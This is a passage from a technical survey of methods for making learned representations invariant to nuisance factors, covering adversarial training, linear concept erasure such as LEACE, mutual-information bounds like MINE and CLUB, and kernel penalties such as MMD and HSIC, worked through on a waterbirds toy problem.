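The last term depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. Against a perfect adversary, the classifier minimises its loss plus λ times the mutual information between its prediction and the nuisance given the label. This mutual information is zero exactly when the conditional constraint holds. Louppe and colleagues prove the version of this result without Y. For domains with equal weight, Li and colleagues obtain the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the feature distributions, which is the same quantity.

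In the toy problem we can compute every term (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms):

| Predictor | L_f | Best adversary's loss, given Y | I(f; Z given Y) | I(f; Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training (B and C) | 0.252 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| C only | 0.500 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.120 |
| Constant | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |

With the conditional adversary, the predictor that uses only C always has a lower total than the constant predictor, and it has a lower total than plain training once λ exceeds about 0.76. With the marginal adversary, it has the lowest total of the three only when λ is between about 0.43 and 1.6.

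### What a weak adversary misses

Real adversaries are not optimal, and the derivation shows what happens then. The adversary's loss is H(Z | f, Y) plus its average KL divergence from the truth, so the dependence that training registers is

H(Z | Y) − L_r = I(f; Z | Y) − (average KL divergence).

The adversary's estimate is at most the true dependence. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, make the same point about the marginal version, where the adversarial loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information but no upper bound. Driving that lower bound to zero therefore does not show that the mutual information is small. They suggest over-training the adversary to close the gap, but prefer to use an upper bound, an approach that belongs with the mutual-information penalties.

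An adversary can fall short because it has too little capacity. Suppose the representation contains a coin toss U and, as in the previous section, the exclusive-or of U and the background. A linear adversary given both bits does no better than chance, but a network with one hidden layer can compute the background exactly by comparing them. With the linear adversary, the penalty is therefore zero even though the representation determines Z, and a label predictor with a hidden layer can use that information. This is why the bound in Ganin and colleagues applies only if the adversary can represent every function that the label predictor can.

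An adversary with plenty of capacity can still lag behind the extractor. If the extractor swaps the codes for water and land, an adversary that was always right becomes always wrong until it retrains. Its loss is then very high, which lowers the classifier's penalty even though the swap removed no information.

### Fresh attackers

The obvious check is to freeze the trained representation and train a new classifier, usually called an attacker or probe, to predict Z from it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, did this for tweets. Their networks predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and were trained with an adversary to remove information about race, gender or age. Race was a dialect label inferred from the tweet author's words and location. They balanced the data so that chance accuracy was 50%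 for every attribute and no attribute correlated with the task.

During training, the adversary stayed near chance for every attribute. In the sentiment network it scored 49.0% on race after 50 passes through the data. A new attacker with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, scored 56.0%.

| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy, adversary in training |
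|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

So adversarial training removed much of the information about race but little about gender or age. Elazar and Goldberg considered whether the network had removed the information only from its training examples, but attackers also succeeded on those examples. The attacker for race did even better on 166,000 unseen tweets, at 59.7%. Since the attacker had no more capacity than the adversary, the lag described above seems a more plausible cause of the remaining leakage than a lack of capacity.

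Other researchers have since found the same gap. *PASS* (2025) compared several adversarial privacy methods and found that all of them looked safe against the adversary used in training but leaked significantly more to a newly trained one. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), plain logistic regression recovered considerable information after adversarial training. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) used five kinds of independent probe and reported that most well-known methods fail to remove demographic information.

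Measured leakage also depends on the attacker's strength. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) tested image encoders on CelebA with a standard probe, then with a wider and deeper one trained for ten times as long. With the stronger probe, measured leakage rose from 0.552 to 0.571 for an adversarially trained encoder and from 0.564 to 0.572 for an encoder with no privacy training. The adversarial encoder's apparent advantage shrank from 0.012 to 0.001.

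Even if an attacker can recover the nuisance from a representation, the predictions may not depend on it, because the final layer may ignore that information. Parikh and colleagues argue that being able to decode a group from a representation does not by itself explain unequal performance. For robustness, the more direct check is to train the attacker to predict the nuisance from f(X) and Y. But an adversary's failure to predict the nuisance is no evidence of independence, either in the representation or in the predictions.

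### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried several ways to strengthen adversarial training. For race in the sentiment task, it did not help to enlarge the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, reset its weights at intervals, or change λ. At λ = 5 the network stopped learning the task. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network did not learn the main task. For gender and age, some larger adversaries did help, though no single setting was best in every case.

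They also built a version of the data in which race correlated with sentiment, the case that matters for a nuisance factor. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, so it could not do well just by recognising sentiment. The attacker reached 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. Larger single adversaries worked less well, with attackers reaching up to 69.4%.

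Adversarial penalties are difficult to use partly because training can be unstable. *Stabilizing Adversarial Nets With Prediction Methods* (2017) trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones while ignoring specks of noise, which appeared on 70% of the odd digits and 30% of the even ones. Training was unstable with the Adam optimiser at its default learning rate. Adding a prediction step, which extrapolates one network's latest update before the other is updated, made it stable.

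Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, address the lag more directly, in a method for removing gender or ethnicity from face-recognition features:

- They store features from earlier training steps and keep training the adversary on them, so that it does not forget directions the extractor has abandoned for the moment.
- The adversary has a linear part and a nonlinear part.
- The extractor maximises the entropy of the adversary's prediction. Its target is an undecided adversary, so swapping the codes no longer pays.
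- They rescale the adversary's inputs, because the extractor could otherwise confuse it by squeezing all features into a tiny region.

When the strongest of four kinds of attacker could predict gender with at most 52.5% accuracy, the features still verified 82.4% of matching faces at a fixed rate of false matches, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method. However, in an ablation, the gain came from the starting point of training and from a term that preserves the similarity between images of the same person, so it is weak evidence that the stored features help. Gender information cannot be fully removed in this application, because a feature vector that identifies a person also determines that person's recorded gender.

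Parikh and colleagues got the best results with fair normalizing flows, which match the groups' distributions directly, without an adversary. On the Adult income data, the conditional version lowered the probes' score within labels from 0.99 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier's AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) fell from 0.89 to 0.86. With the marginal version, the AUROC fell to 0.79, and the probes still scored 0.85 within labels.

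### Linear erasure in closed form

If the adversary is linear, we can solve the game exactly. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLACE, as a game between a linear predictor of the nuisance and a linear map of limited rank that tries to defeat it. *LEACE* (2023) replaced the game with a formula. It relies on the fact that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of Z, or equivalently when the covariance between φ and Z is zero. Among all linear maps (plus a shift) that achieve this, LEACE changes the representation least:

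φ′ = φ − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{−1/2} (φ − μ).

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of φ. Read from right to left, the formula centres the features and transforms them to have unit variance and no correlation. P then picks out the part that covaries with Z, and Σ^{1/2} returns this part to the original scale so it can be subtracted. For a binary nuisance, this removes only one direction. The method needs no λ or training loop and leaves the network unchanged.

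The guarantee covers only linear adversaries on the data used for fitting. In the coin-toss example, the averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing and a small network still recovers the background. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured this on CelebA portraits with four large image models and 85 pairs of attributes. After LEACE, a linear attacker had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and 0.538 to 0.554 on new data. A small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903.

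LEACE also enforces the marginal version of its constraint, with the consequences that the causal graph would lead us to expect. Let the representation in the toy problem be the pair (B, C). LEACE replaces B with a constant and C with

C − 0.48 · (B − 0.5).

This new feature averages 0.5 on both backgrounds. But among waterbirds it averages 0.56 on water and 1.04 on land, where C averaged 0.8 on both. The formula equalised the overall averages by adding background information to a feature that had none. He and colleagues prove that when a binary label and nuisance are associated, a representation whose averages still differ between labels cannot satisfy the linear constraint both overall and within each label.

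Their remedy, TC-LEACE, removes the directions in which φ covaries with Z among examples that share a label. In the toy problem, it leaves C unchanged and turns B into a rescaled copy of C. They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from one hospital, with a collapsed lung as the label and a chest tube as the nuisance factor. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so 88% of the images with a tube show the condition, compared with 11% of those without.

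| AUROC | Unmodified | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube among images with the same diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The conditional version recovers about three quarters of what the linear classifier lost and leaks no more information within a diagnosis than the other version. Neither version comes close to stopping a nonlinear attacker. The direction for patients without a collapsed lung is imprecise because its estimate relies on only about 100 images with a tube. On CelebA, TC-LEACE had a clear advantage only for strongly associated pairs of attributes, and most pairs are weakly associated.

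He and colleagues also tried regressing the features on the nuisance and keeping the residuals, as LEACE does when Z is known for every input. Within diagnoses, a nonlinear attacker's AUROC was 0.066 to 0.142 higher on the residuals than on the unmodified features, as the toy calculation would suggest.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces another successor, SPLINCE, which also requires the covariance between features and label to stay unchanged. A linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE, so the added requirement does not recover the lost accuracy in that case. On the X-rays, the two methods' results differed by at most 0.009.

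Erasing nonlinear information requires a different kind of method. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) maps the points of one group exactly onto those of the other, so no adversary can tell the groups apart. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains a representation that is independent of the nuisance but allows the input to be reconstructed when combined with the nuisance. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the information gradually and track how much useful information is lost with it. Less is lost when the representation comes from a more capable model. However, He and colleagues show that when the label Y and the nuisance Z are associated, any representation that satisfies φ ⊥ Z and is still informative about Y must depend on Z within labels.

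## Mutual-information penalties

Training against a perfect adversary amounts to penalising the mutual information between the prediction and the nuisance, but real adversaries underestimate it. Other penalties compute, bound or estimate the mutual information directly.

### Definition, and the toy problem in bits

Mutual information compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur under independence:

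I(f; Z) = Σ p(f, z) · log [ p(f, z) / (p(f) · p(z)) ], summed over all pairs (f, z).

This is the KL divergence from the actual joint distribution to the product of the two separate distributions, so it is zero exactly when the marginal constraint holds. Conditional mutual information applies the formula among examples with the same label and averages over labels:

I(f; Z | Y) = Σ_y P(y) · Σ p(f, z | y) · log [ p(f, z | y) / (p(f | y) · p(z | y)) ].

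Each label's term is again a KL divergence, so the total is zero exactly when the conditional constraint holds.

The previous section measured mutual information in nats; base-2 logarithms give it in bits. In the toy problem, C and Z are both 1 in 37% of the images and both 0 in another 37%, where independence would give 25% each. Hence

I(C; Z) = 0.74 · log₂(0.37/0.25) + 0.26 · log₂(0.13/0.25) = 0.173 bits.

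Among waterbirds, B and Z are both 1 in 90% of images and both 0 in 10%. If they were independent, these shares would be 81% and 1%. Their mutual information among waterbirds is therefore 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.81) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.01) = 0.469 bits, and it is the same among landbirds.

| Feature | Marginal penalty, I(·; Z) | Conditional penalty, I(·; Z given Y) |
|---|---|---|
| B (the background) | 1 bit | 0.469 bits |
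| C (the bird) | 0.173 bits | 0 bits |

The conditional penalty on B is below 1 bit because the label alone already gives 0.531 bits about the background.

### Why most penalties need a bound

If the prediction and the nuisance take few values, we can compute the sum from counts. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* does roughly this during training, but uses the predicted probabilities in each batch so that its estimate of the conditional mutual information is differentiable. Rare combinations of label and nuisance make such estimates noisy. For example, a batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains, on average, only 1.5 waterbirds on land.

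Mutual information is harder to compute for a representation with hundreds of continuous features, because the formula needs probability densities that nobody knows. We have to bound or estimate it instead. Most earlier work studied lower bounds, which, like an imperfect adversary, can miss dependence that remains. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) therefore argue in *CLUB* that minimisation calls for an upper bound, which can reach zero only if the mutual information is zero.

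### An upper bound from compression and reconstruction

Moyer and colleagues derive an upper bound that involves no adversary. Their encoder draws φ at random from a normal distribution whose mean a network computes from the input. Without this noise, a continuous representation would generally carry infinite information about the input. The derivation has four steps.

1. Split the information that φ carries about X and Z together in two ways: I(φ; Z) + I(φ; X | Z) = I(φ; X) + I(φ; Z | X).
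2. The encoder sees only X, so once we know X, φ tells us nothing more about Z. The last term is therefore zero, and I(φ; Z) = I(φ; X) − I(φ; X | Z).
3. Write I(φ; X | Z) as a drop in entropy, H(X | Z) − H(X | φ, Z).
4. Train a decoder d(x | φ, z) to reconstruct the input from the representation and the nuisance. Its average loss, −E[log d(x | φ, z)], is never smaller than H(X | φ, Z).

The result is

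I(φ; Z) ≤ I(φ; X) − E[log d(x | φ, z)] − H(X | Z).

The first term rewards compression and the second rewards accurate reconstruction. The third depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. Because the decoder receives the nuisance separately, storing the nuisance in φ costs compression without improving reconstruction. In the toy problem, where the input is the pair (B, C), a perfect decoder makes the bound exact:

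| Representation | Compression term | Reconstruction term | Sum minus H(X given Z) = 0.827 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1.827 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.827 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.173 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.827 | 0 |

B and C each carry one bit of information about the input. But the decoder already has the background, so C lets it reconstruct the whole input, while B doesn't help.

The compression term still needs an approximation, because it compares each input's distribution over φ with the mixture of these distributions over all inputs. Moyer and colleagues replace it with the average KL divergence between the distributions for pairs of inputs in a batch, which has a closed form for normal distributions. By Jensen's inequality, the replacement is on average at least as large as the original, so the upper bound still holds, though it may be loose. The full classifier has an encoder, a label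 predictor and a decoder, but only training requires the decoder and Z.

For real images H(X | Z) is unknown, so we can't tell from the penalty's value how much dependence remains. We still have to train a new attacker to measure that. The bound also concerns the marginal constraint, so C is penalized for 0.173 bits in the last column of the table. All four steps remain valid if we condition every term on Y, which means also giving the decoder the label and comparing each input only with inputs of the same class.

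Moyer and colleagues compared their method with an adversarial one and with the variational fair autoencoder, which uses a kernel penalty. They used the Adult dataset, where the nuisance was gender, and a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, where it was age. They trained new attackers on each finished representation.

| Dataset and method | Attacker's accuracy | Accuracy on the label |
|---|---|---|
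| Adult, always guessing the majority | 67.5% | 75.2% |
| Adult, adversarial | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| Adult, kernel | 88.2% | 84.2% |
| Adult, compression and reconstruction | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| German, always guessing the majority | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| German, adversarial | 81.1% | 69.5% |
| German, kernel | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| German, compression and reconstruction | 69.8% | 71.0% |

On Adult, the new method leaked the least to attackers with zero to three hidden layers, with no loss of accuracy, but the attacker still beat guessing by 10 points. The adversarial baseline may be better than these results suggest, because Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low leakage its inventors had reported and found that its training got stuck in poor solutions. *Scanner invariant representations for diffusion MRI harmonization* (Moyer, Ver Steeg and colleagues, 2020) later adapted the approach to remove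 differences between scanners and sites from brain images.

### MINE, a lower bound

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced MINE, which trains a network T to score pairs of values. It uses the inequality

I(φ; Z) ≥ E_real[T(φ, z)] − log E_shuffled[exp T(φ, z)].

Real pairs come from the same example. Shuffled pairs come from permuting the nuisance values within a batch, which breaks any dependence. The best T is the logarithm of p(φ, z) / (p(φ) · p(z)), and with it the two sides are equal. A worse T gives a smaller value, and a T that scores every pair the same gives zero.

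When MINE is used as a penalty, the encoder is trained to lower the estimate while T is trained to raise it, so training is again adversarial. A weak or outdated T therefore misses dependence, as a weak adversary does. MINE's objective also contains the logarithm of a batch average, which biases the gradients for T. Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias by replacing a batch average in the gradient with a moving average over many batches.

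*MIMM-X* (2025) uses MINE for medical images with several spurious factors. It divides the features into one part for the diagnosis and one part for each factor, and minimises the mutual information between the diagnosis part and all the others together. The penalty is marginal, so it discourages accurate features whenever the diagnosis and a factor are correlated in the training data.

### CLUB, an upper bound under a condition

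Cheng and colleagues' estimator, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB), starts from the conditional distribution p(z | φ):

I_CLUB = E_real[log p(z | φ)] − E_shuffled[log p(z | φ)].

This is an upper bound because it exceeds the true mutual information by the average over z of log p(z) − E_φ[log p(z | φ)]. This gap is never negative, since p(z) is the average of p(z | φ) over φ, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The gap is zero only when z and φ are independent.

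The bound can be very loose. For C in the toy problem it gives 0.362 bits, about twice the true value. For B it is infinite, because half the shuffled pairs combine a background with a feature value that never occurs with it before shuffling. This looseness does not harm the right solution, C, when the bound is used as a penalty within labels, because the bound is then zero for C.

In practice p(z | φ) is unknown, and a network q(z | φ) has to take its place. Each training step first updates q to predict the nuisance from φ, then updates the encoder to lower the estimate. So q is an adversary like the one in the previous section, and the difference lies in the shuffled term. With a learned q, the estimate is certain to be an upper bound only if q is at least as close to the true joint distribution as to the independent one:

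KL(p(φ, z) ‖ p(φ) q(z | φ)) ≤ KL(p(φ) p(z) ‖ p(φ) q(z | φ)).

If the condition fails, the error is still smaller than ε whenever q is within a KL divergence of ε from the true conditional distribution. There is no such bound for a poor q. For example, if q always outputs 50%, the estimate is zero for every representation. A q that has not adapted to a change in the encoder is even worse. If the encoder swaps the two values of C, the estimate for the toy problem drops to −0.362 bits until q adapts.

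Some later work drops or relaxes the condition. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) states the bound for any q, but a q that always answers 50% is a counterexample. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) uses a variant whose guarantee requires an optimal scoring network, but trains an approximate one before each encoder update.

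Cheng and colleagues tested the estimators on domain adaptation between collections of digit images. One encoder extracted content, another extracted the domain, and training minimised the mutual information between their outputs. The figures show accuracy on the target collection. The "fixed normal" method is another upper bound, which compares the encoder's output with a standard normal distribution.

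| Estimator | MNIST to MNIST-M | MNIST to USPS | USPS to MNIST | SVHN to MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source data only) | 59.9% | 76.7% | 63.4% | 67.1% |
| MINE (lower bound) | 88.4% | 98.1% | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Fixed normal (upper bound) | 76.4% | 97.1% | 96.3% | 81.5% |
| CLUB, one shuffled pair per example | 94.6% | 98.9% | 98.1% | 90.6% |

CLUB beat MINE on all four tasks, by 0.8 to 7.2 points. But the other upper bound did worse than MINE on three of them, so using an upper bound does not guarantee better results. A loose upper bound can lead the encoder to discard useful information.

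### Conditional estimators

To estimate I(φ; Z | Y), we need shuffled examples in which φ and Z are independent but each keeps its relation to Y. With a few classes, we can shuffle the nuisance values among examples with the same label. This fails when Y is continuous, because hardly any two examples share a value. Mukherjee, Asnani and Kannan (2019), in *CCMI*, compare three solutions:

- Swap nuisance values between examples whose labels are nearly equal.
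- Train a generative model to produce nuisance values for a given label.
- Use the identity I(φ; Z | Y) = I(φ; (Z, Y)) − I(φ; Y) and estimate the two terms separately.

They found MINE unstable in high dimensions, so they instead train a classifier to distinguish real examples from shuffled ones and convert its probabilities into the ratio in the definition. Taking the difference of two estimates worked best. Their estimators gave good results with 100-dimensional variables, while a standard nearest-neighbour method failed beyond five dimensions. *Neural Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information Using Nearest Neighbors Sampling* (Molavipour, Bassi and Skoglund, 2020) develops the swapping approach further and proves that its estimators converge to the true value as the amount of data grows.

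These methods aim at accurate measurement, and what measures well may train badly. The difference of two lower bounds is a bound in neither direction, so an encoder could lower the penalty by inflating the estimate of I(φ; Y). A penalty can avoid this with a different identity,

I((φ, Y); Z) = I(Y; Z) + I(φ; Z | Y).

The first term on the right depends only on the data (0.531 bits in the toy problem), so minimising the left side also minimises the conditional mutual information. Shuffling Z across the whole batch is enough to estimate the left side, as long as each φ stays with its own label.

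### What finite samples allow

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on every estimator of this kind. Suppose that, whatever the distribution, an estimator computed from N examples stays below the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. Then for N ≥ 50, with probability at least 96%, its value is at most

2 ln N + 5 nats.

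Certifying 50 nats would therefore take about 6 billion examples. Intuitively, this is because MINE's second term is the average of an exponential. An event with a probability of 1/N can dominate that average, yet N examples miss it at least a quarter of the time, so a cautious estimate has to allow for having missed such an event. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a theorem by Belghazi and colleagues, which had implied that far fewer examples were enough for accurate estimates.

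Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, show that MINE is also noisy. With its best possible T and a large batch of n pairs, the variance of the estimate is at least about (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true mutual information in nats. At 10 nats, getting the variance down to 1 requires a batch of at least about 22,000 pairs.

Neither limit matters for most nuisances in this literature, because the mutual information with a binary background can't exceed 1 bit (0.69 nats), well below McAllester and Stratos's ceiling of 22 nats for the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds. They matter when the nuisance is itself complex, such as a whole feature vector, or when a method estimates I(φ; X).

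For a penalty, an estimator's accuracy matters more when mutual information is near zero, because training pushes it toward zero. Song and Ermon tested whether estimators satisfy basic properties of mutual information, for example that it is zero for independent variables and that processing a variable never increases it. On images, no estimator passed every test. Estimators that model probability densities failed when the mutual information was low. Those that score pairs, like MINE, failed when it was high, which is less serious for a penalty.

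### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck resembles these penalties but never uses Z. It maximises

I(φ; Y) − β · I(φ; X),

which keeps information about the label and charges for all information about the input. This can remove a nuisance that has no association with the label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, cite a bound by Achille and Soatto for this case. If I(Z; Y) = 0 and φ keeps everything the input reveals about the label, then

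I(φ; Z) ≤ I(φ; X) − I(X; Y),

so compressing φ further leaves less room for the nuisance. In the toy problem's balanced distribution, B says nothing about the bird and costs β to keep, so the bottleneck drops it.

In the correlated training data, the bottleneck favors the nuisance B over C because each takes one bit to encode, but B provides 0.531 bits about the label and C only 0.278. Of four representations (B, C, both or a constant), B alone is optimal for every β between about 0.13 and 0.53, and C alone is never optimal.

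Zhang and colleagues split the compression term into I(φ; X) = I(φ; Y) + I(φ; X | Y) and add a separate penalty on the second part, the variation within a class. This part is at least as large as I(φ; Z | Y), so driving it to zero would remove the nuisance within labels. But it also counts harmless variation, and the toy problem shows how much that matters:

| Feature | I(·; X) | I(·; X given Y) | I(·; Z given Y) |
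|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| C | 1 | 0.722 | 0 |

C varies more within a class than B does, because the blurry view of the feet is wrong more often than the background. A penalty on within-class variation therefore also favours B, and only the penalty that uses Z favours C.

Zhang and colleagues tested their two penalties together on BloodMNIST, a dataset of blood-cell images. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, rose from 63.5% to 72.2% with 1% of the training data and from 92.9% to 94.5% with all of it. These gains are evidence that compression reduces overfitting when data are scarce. The tests did not measure robustness to correlation shift, because the association between nuisance and label did not change.

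### Conditional penalties in recent experiments

In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) start from a penalty on I(φ; E | Y), summed over pairs of environments. They prove that if a representation satisfies the constraint exactly, adding environments can lower but not raise the information it keeps about the label. To limit this loss, they use a network with six experts (small subnetworks), each of which aligns only the classes and environments it mainly handles. In training, they replace the mutual information with an optimal-transport distance between the class-conditional distributions.

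The experiments tested variants of one architecture on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, holding out one style at a time.

| What the penalty aligns | Accuracy on the held-out style |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% |
| All pairs of environments | 87.1% |
| Random pairs | 87.0% |
| Pairs chosen by the experts | 89.0% |
| Pairs chosen by the experts, with extra terms that make experts specialise | 90.9% |

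Aligning everything lowered accuracy by two points, as the theorem would suggest. Aligning only chosen pairs brought accuracy back to its level without alignment, and adding the extra terms raised it above that level. The test also used a new drawing style, which differs from a correlation shift, so the result is stronger evidence that the constraint can lower accuracy than that it can help.

*Controlling Dependence in Implicit Generative Models via Spread Mutual Information* (2026) tested the conditional penalty on Waterbirds. The experiment trained a 64-dimensional representation on top of a frozen image network, penalised its dependence on the background within each class, and then fitted new probes to recover the background. The proposed estimator, spread mutual information, leaked less background information on average than the other mutual-information methods, and less than any other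 method tested when the probe was a neural network. A conditional adversary and a kernel penalty both reached higher worst-group accuracy, although the adversary leaked more to both kinds of probe. Worst-group accuracy also depends on how much information about the bird the representation retains.

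## Kernel penalties

A kernel penalty measures dependence with a formula that compares pairs of examples. It doesn't need a second network, such as an adversary or a trained estimator, which can lag behind the classifier.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel k(a, b) is a function that scores how similar two values are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2σ²)),

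which equals 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls.

Let a and a′ be a classifier's predictions for two random water images, and b and b′ its predictions for two random land images. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between them:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2·E[k(a, b)].

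It is never negative. With a Gaussian kernel it is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution of predictions.

For the toy problem, a simpler kernel is enough. It equals 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they differ. With the rule that follows C, two random water images get the same answer with probability 0.74² + 0.26² = 0.615, and so do two random land images. A water image and a land image get the same answer with probability 0.385, so MMD² is 0.615 + 0.615 − 2·0.385 = 0.46. Among waterbirds alone, all three probabilities are 0.68, so MMD² is zero.

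Each kernel determines the class of functions in the earlier definition of the MMD, and the formula gives the square of the largest difference in average output between the two groups for any function in that class. It therefore plays the same role as a perfect adversary restricted to the class. The linear kernel k(a, b) = a·b compares only the averages of the two groups, as LEACE does, while a Gaussian kernel also detects differences in spread or shape.

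To estimate MMD² from m water images and n land images, we replace each expectation with an average over pairs:

1/(m(m−1)) · Σ_{i≠j} k(a_i, a_j) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ_{i≠j} k(b_i, b_j) − 2/(mn) · Σ_{i,j} k(a_i, b_j).

This estimate is unbiased, and *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) also uses it. *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* (2024) also lists a biased version, which includes pairs of each example with itself.

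For a binary label and nuisance, Veitch and colleagues use these penalties on the classifier's output:

- Marginal: the MMD between predictions with Z = 0 and predictions with Z = 1.
- Conditional: the same MMD computed separately for Y = 0 and Y = 1, then added.

They compute the penalty on each training batch, and its gradient flows back into the network like that of any other loss.

### Small groups in small batches

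The conditional penalty splits each batch into four groups. In the toy problem, a batch of 64 images contains on average 29 waterbirds on water, 29 landbirds on land, and about 3 images of each minority combination. About one batch in six has fewer than two waterbirds on land, which leaves no pair for computing the similarity within that group.

Small groups also make the biased estimate misleading, because it includes each image paired with itself, which always counts as a perfect match. With 3 waterbirds on land and 29 on water, the biased estimate for the rule that follows C averages 0.12 among waterbirds, though the true value is 0. A classifier that gives every bird the same answer scores exactly 0, so minimising the biased estimate favours constant answers. The unbiased estimate averages 0 for both classifiers, but it is noisy and can be negative.

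Larger batches reduce the noise. We can also draw the images for the penalty separately, with equal numbers from each combination, because the conditional MMD doesn't depend on how common each combination is. But neither creates new examples, and Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land.

### Nuisances with many values

If the nuisance is continuous, such as a patient's age, hardly any two examples share a value and there are no groups to compare. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses a second kernel, l, for the similarity of nuisance values. It measures whether examples with similar nuisance values also get similar predictions. For a batch of n examples,

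HSIC = (1/n²) · Σ_{i,j} K̃_ij · l(z_i, z_j).

Here K̃ is the table of similarities k(f_i, f_j) after subtracting each entry's row and column averages and adding back the overall average. As Park and Muandet (2020) explain in *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings*, HSIC measures the distance between the joint distribution of two variables and the product of their separate distributions. Mutual information compares the same two distributions. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only when the two variables are independent.

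With same-or-different kernels in the toy problem, HSIC is the sum of the squared differences between each cell's actual share and its share under independence. For the rule that follows B, the sum is 4 · 0.25² = 0.25 across all images but 4 · 0.09² = 0.032 among waterbirds. MMD² is 2 in both cases. HSIC is smaller among waterbirds because it gives less weight to rare nuisance values, so a λ that works on balanced data may be too small on correlated data.

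When the label takes only a few values, we can compute HSIC separately for each value. A continuous label requires another approach. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) regresses both variables on the conditioning variable and applies HSIC to the residuals. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, give an example where this kind of method fails. Let f = Y·N₁ and Z = Y·N₂, where Y, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables. Then f and Z are independent given Y. Both have mean zero at every value of Y, so regressing on Y removes nothing. But both tend to be large in magnitude when Y is far from zero, so HSIC detects dependence between the residuals. A penalty based on it would raise the loss of a predictor that satisfies the conditional constraint.

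### HSCIC: comparing conditional embeddings

A kernel corresponds to a possibly infinite list of features ψ such that k(a, b) is the inner product of ψ(a) and ψ(b). The average of ψ over a distribution is the distribution's mean embedding, and the MMD is the distance between two mean embeddings. A conditional mean embedding is the average of ψ among examples with a given label. When labels are continuous, we estimate this average by regressing the features on the label, which also uses examples with nearby labels.

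Park and Muandet use these embeddings to define the Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC). At label y it is

HSCIC(y) = ‖ μ(φ, Z | y) − μ(φ | y) ⊗ μ(Z | y) ‖,

where each μ is a conditional mean embedding and ⊗ multiplies every feature of φ by every feature of Z. With suitable kernels, it is zero at y only if the representation and the nuisance are independent among examples with that label. Quinzan and colleagues turned a version of it into a training penalty.

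Estimating HSCIC takes three regressions, two of which involve φ. Since φ changes at every training step, we have to repeat those two on every batch, using only the examples in the batch.

### CIRCE: one regression in advance

Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, avoid the repeated regressions with a measure called CIRCE (Conditional Independence Regression Covariance). They start from a result that the statistician J. J. Daudin proved in 1980. The constraint φ(X) ⊥ Z | Y holds exactly when

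E[ g(φ(X)) · ( h(Z, Y) − E[h(Z, Y) | Y] ) ] = 0

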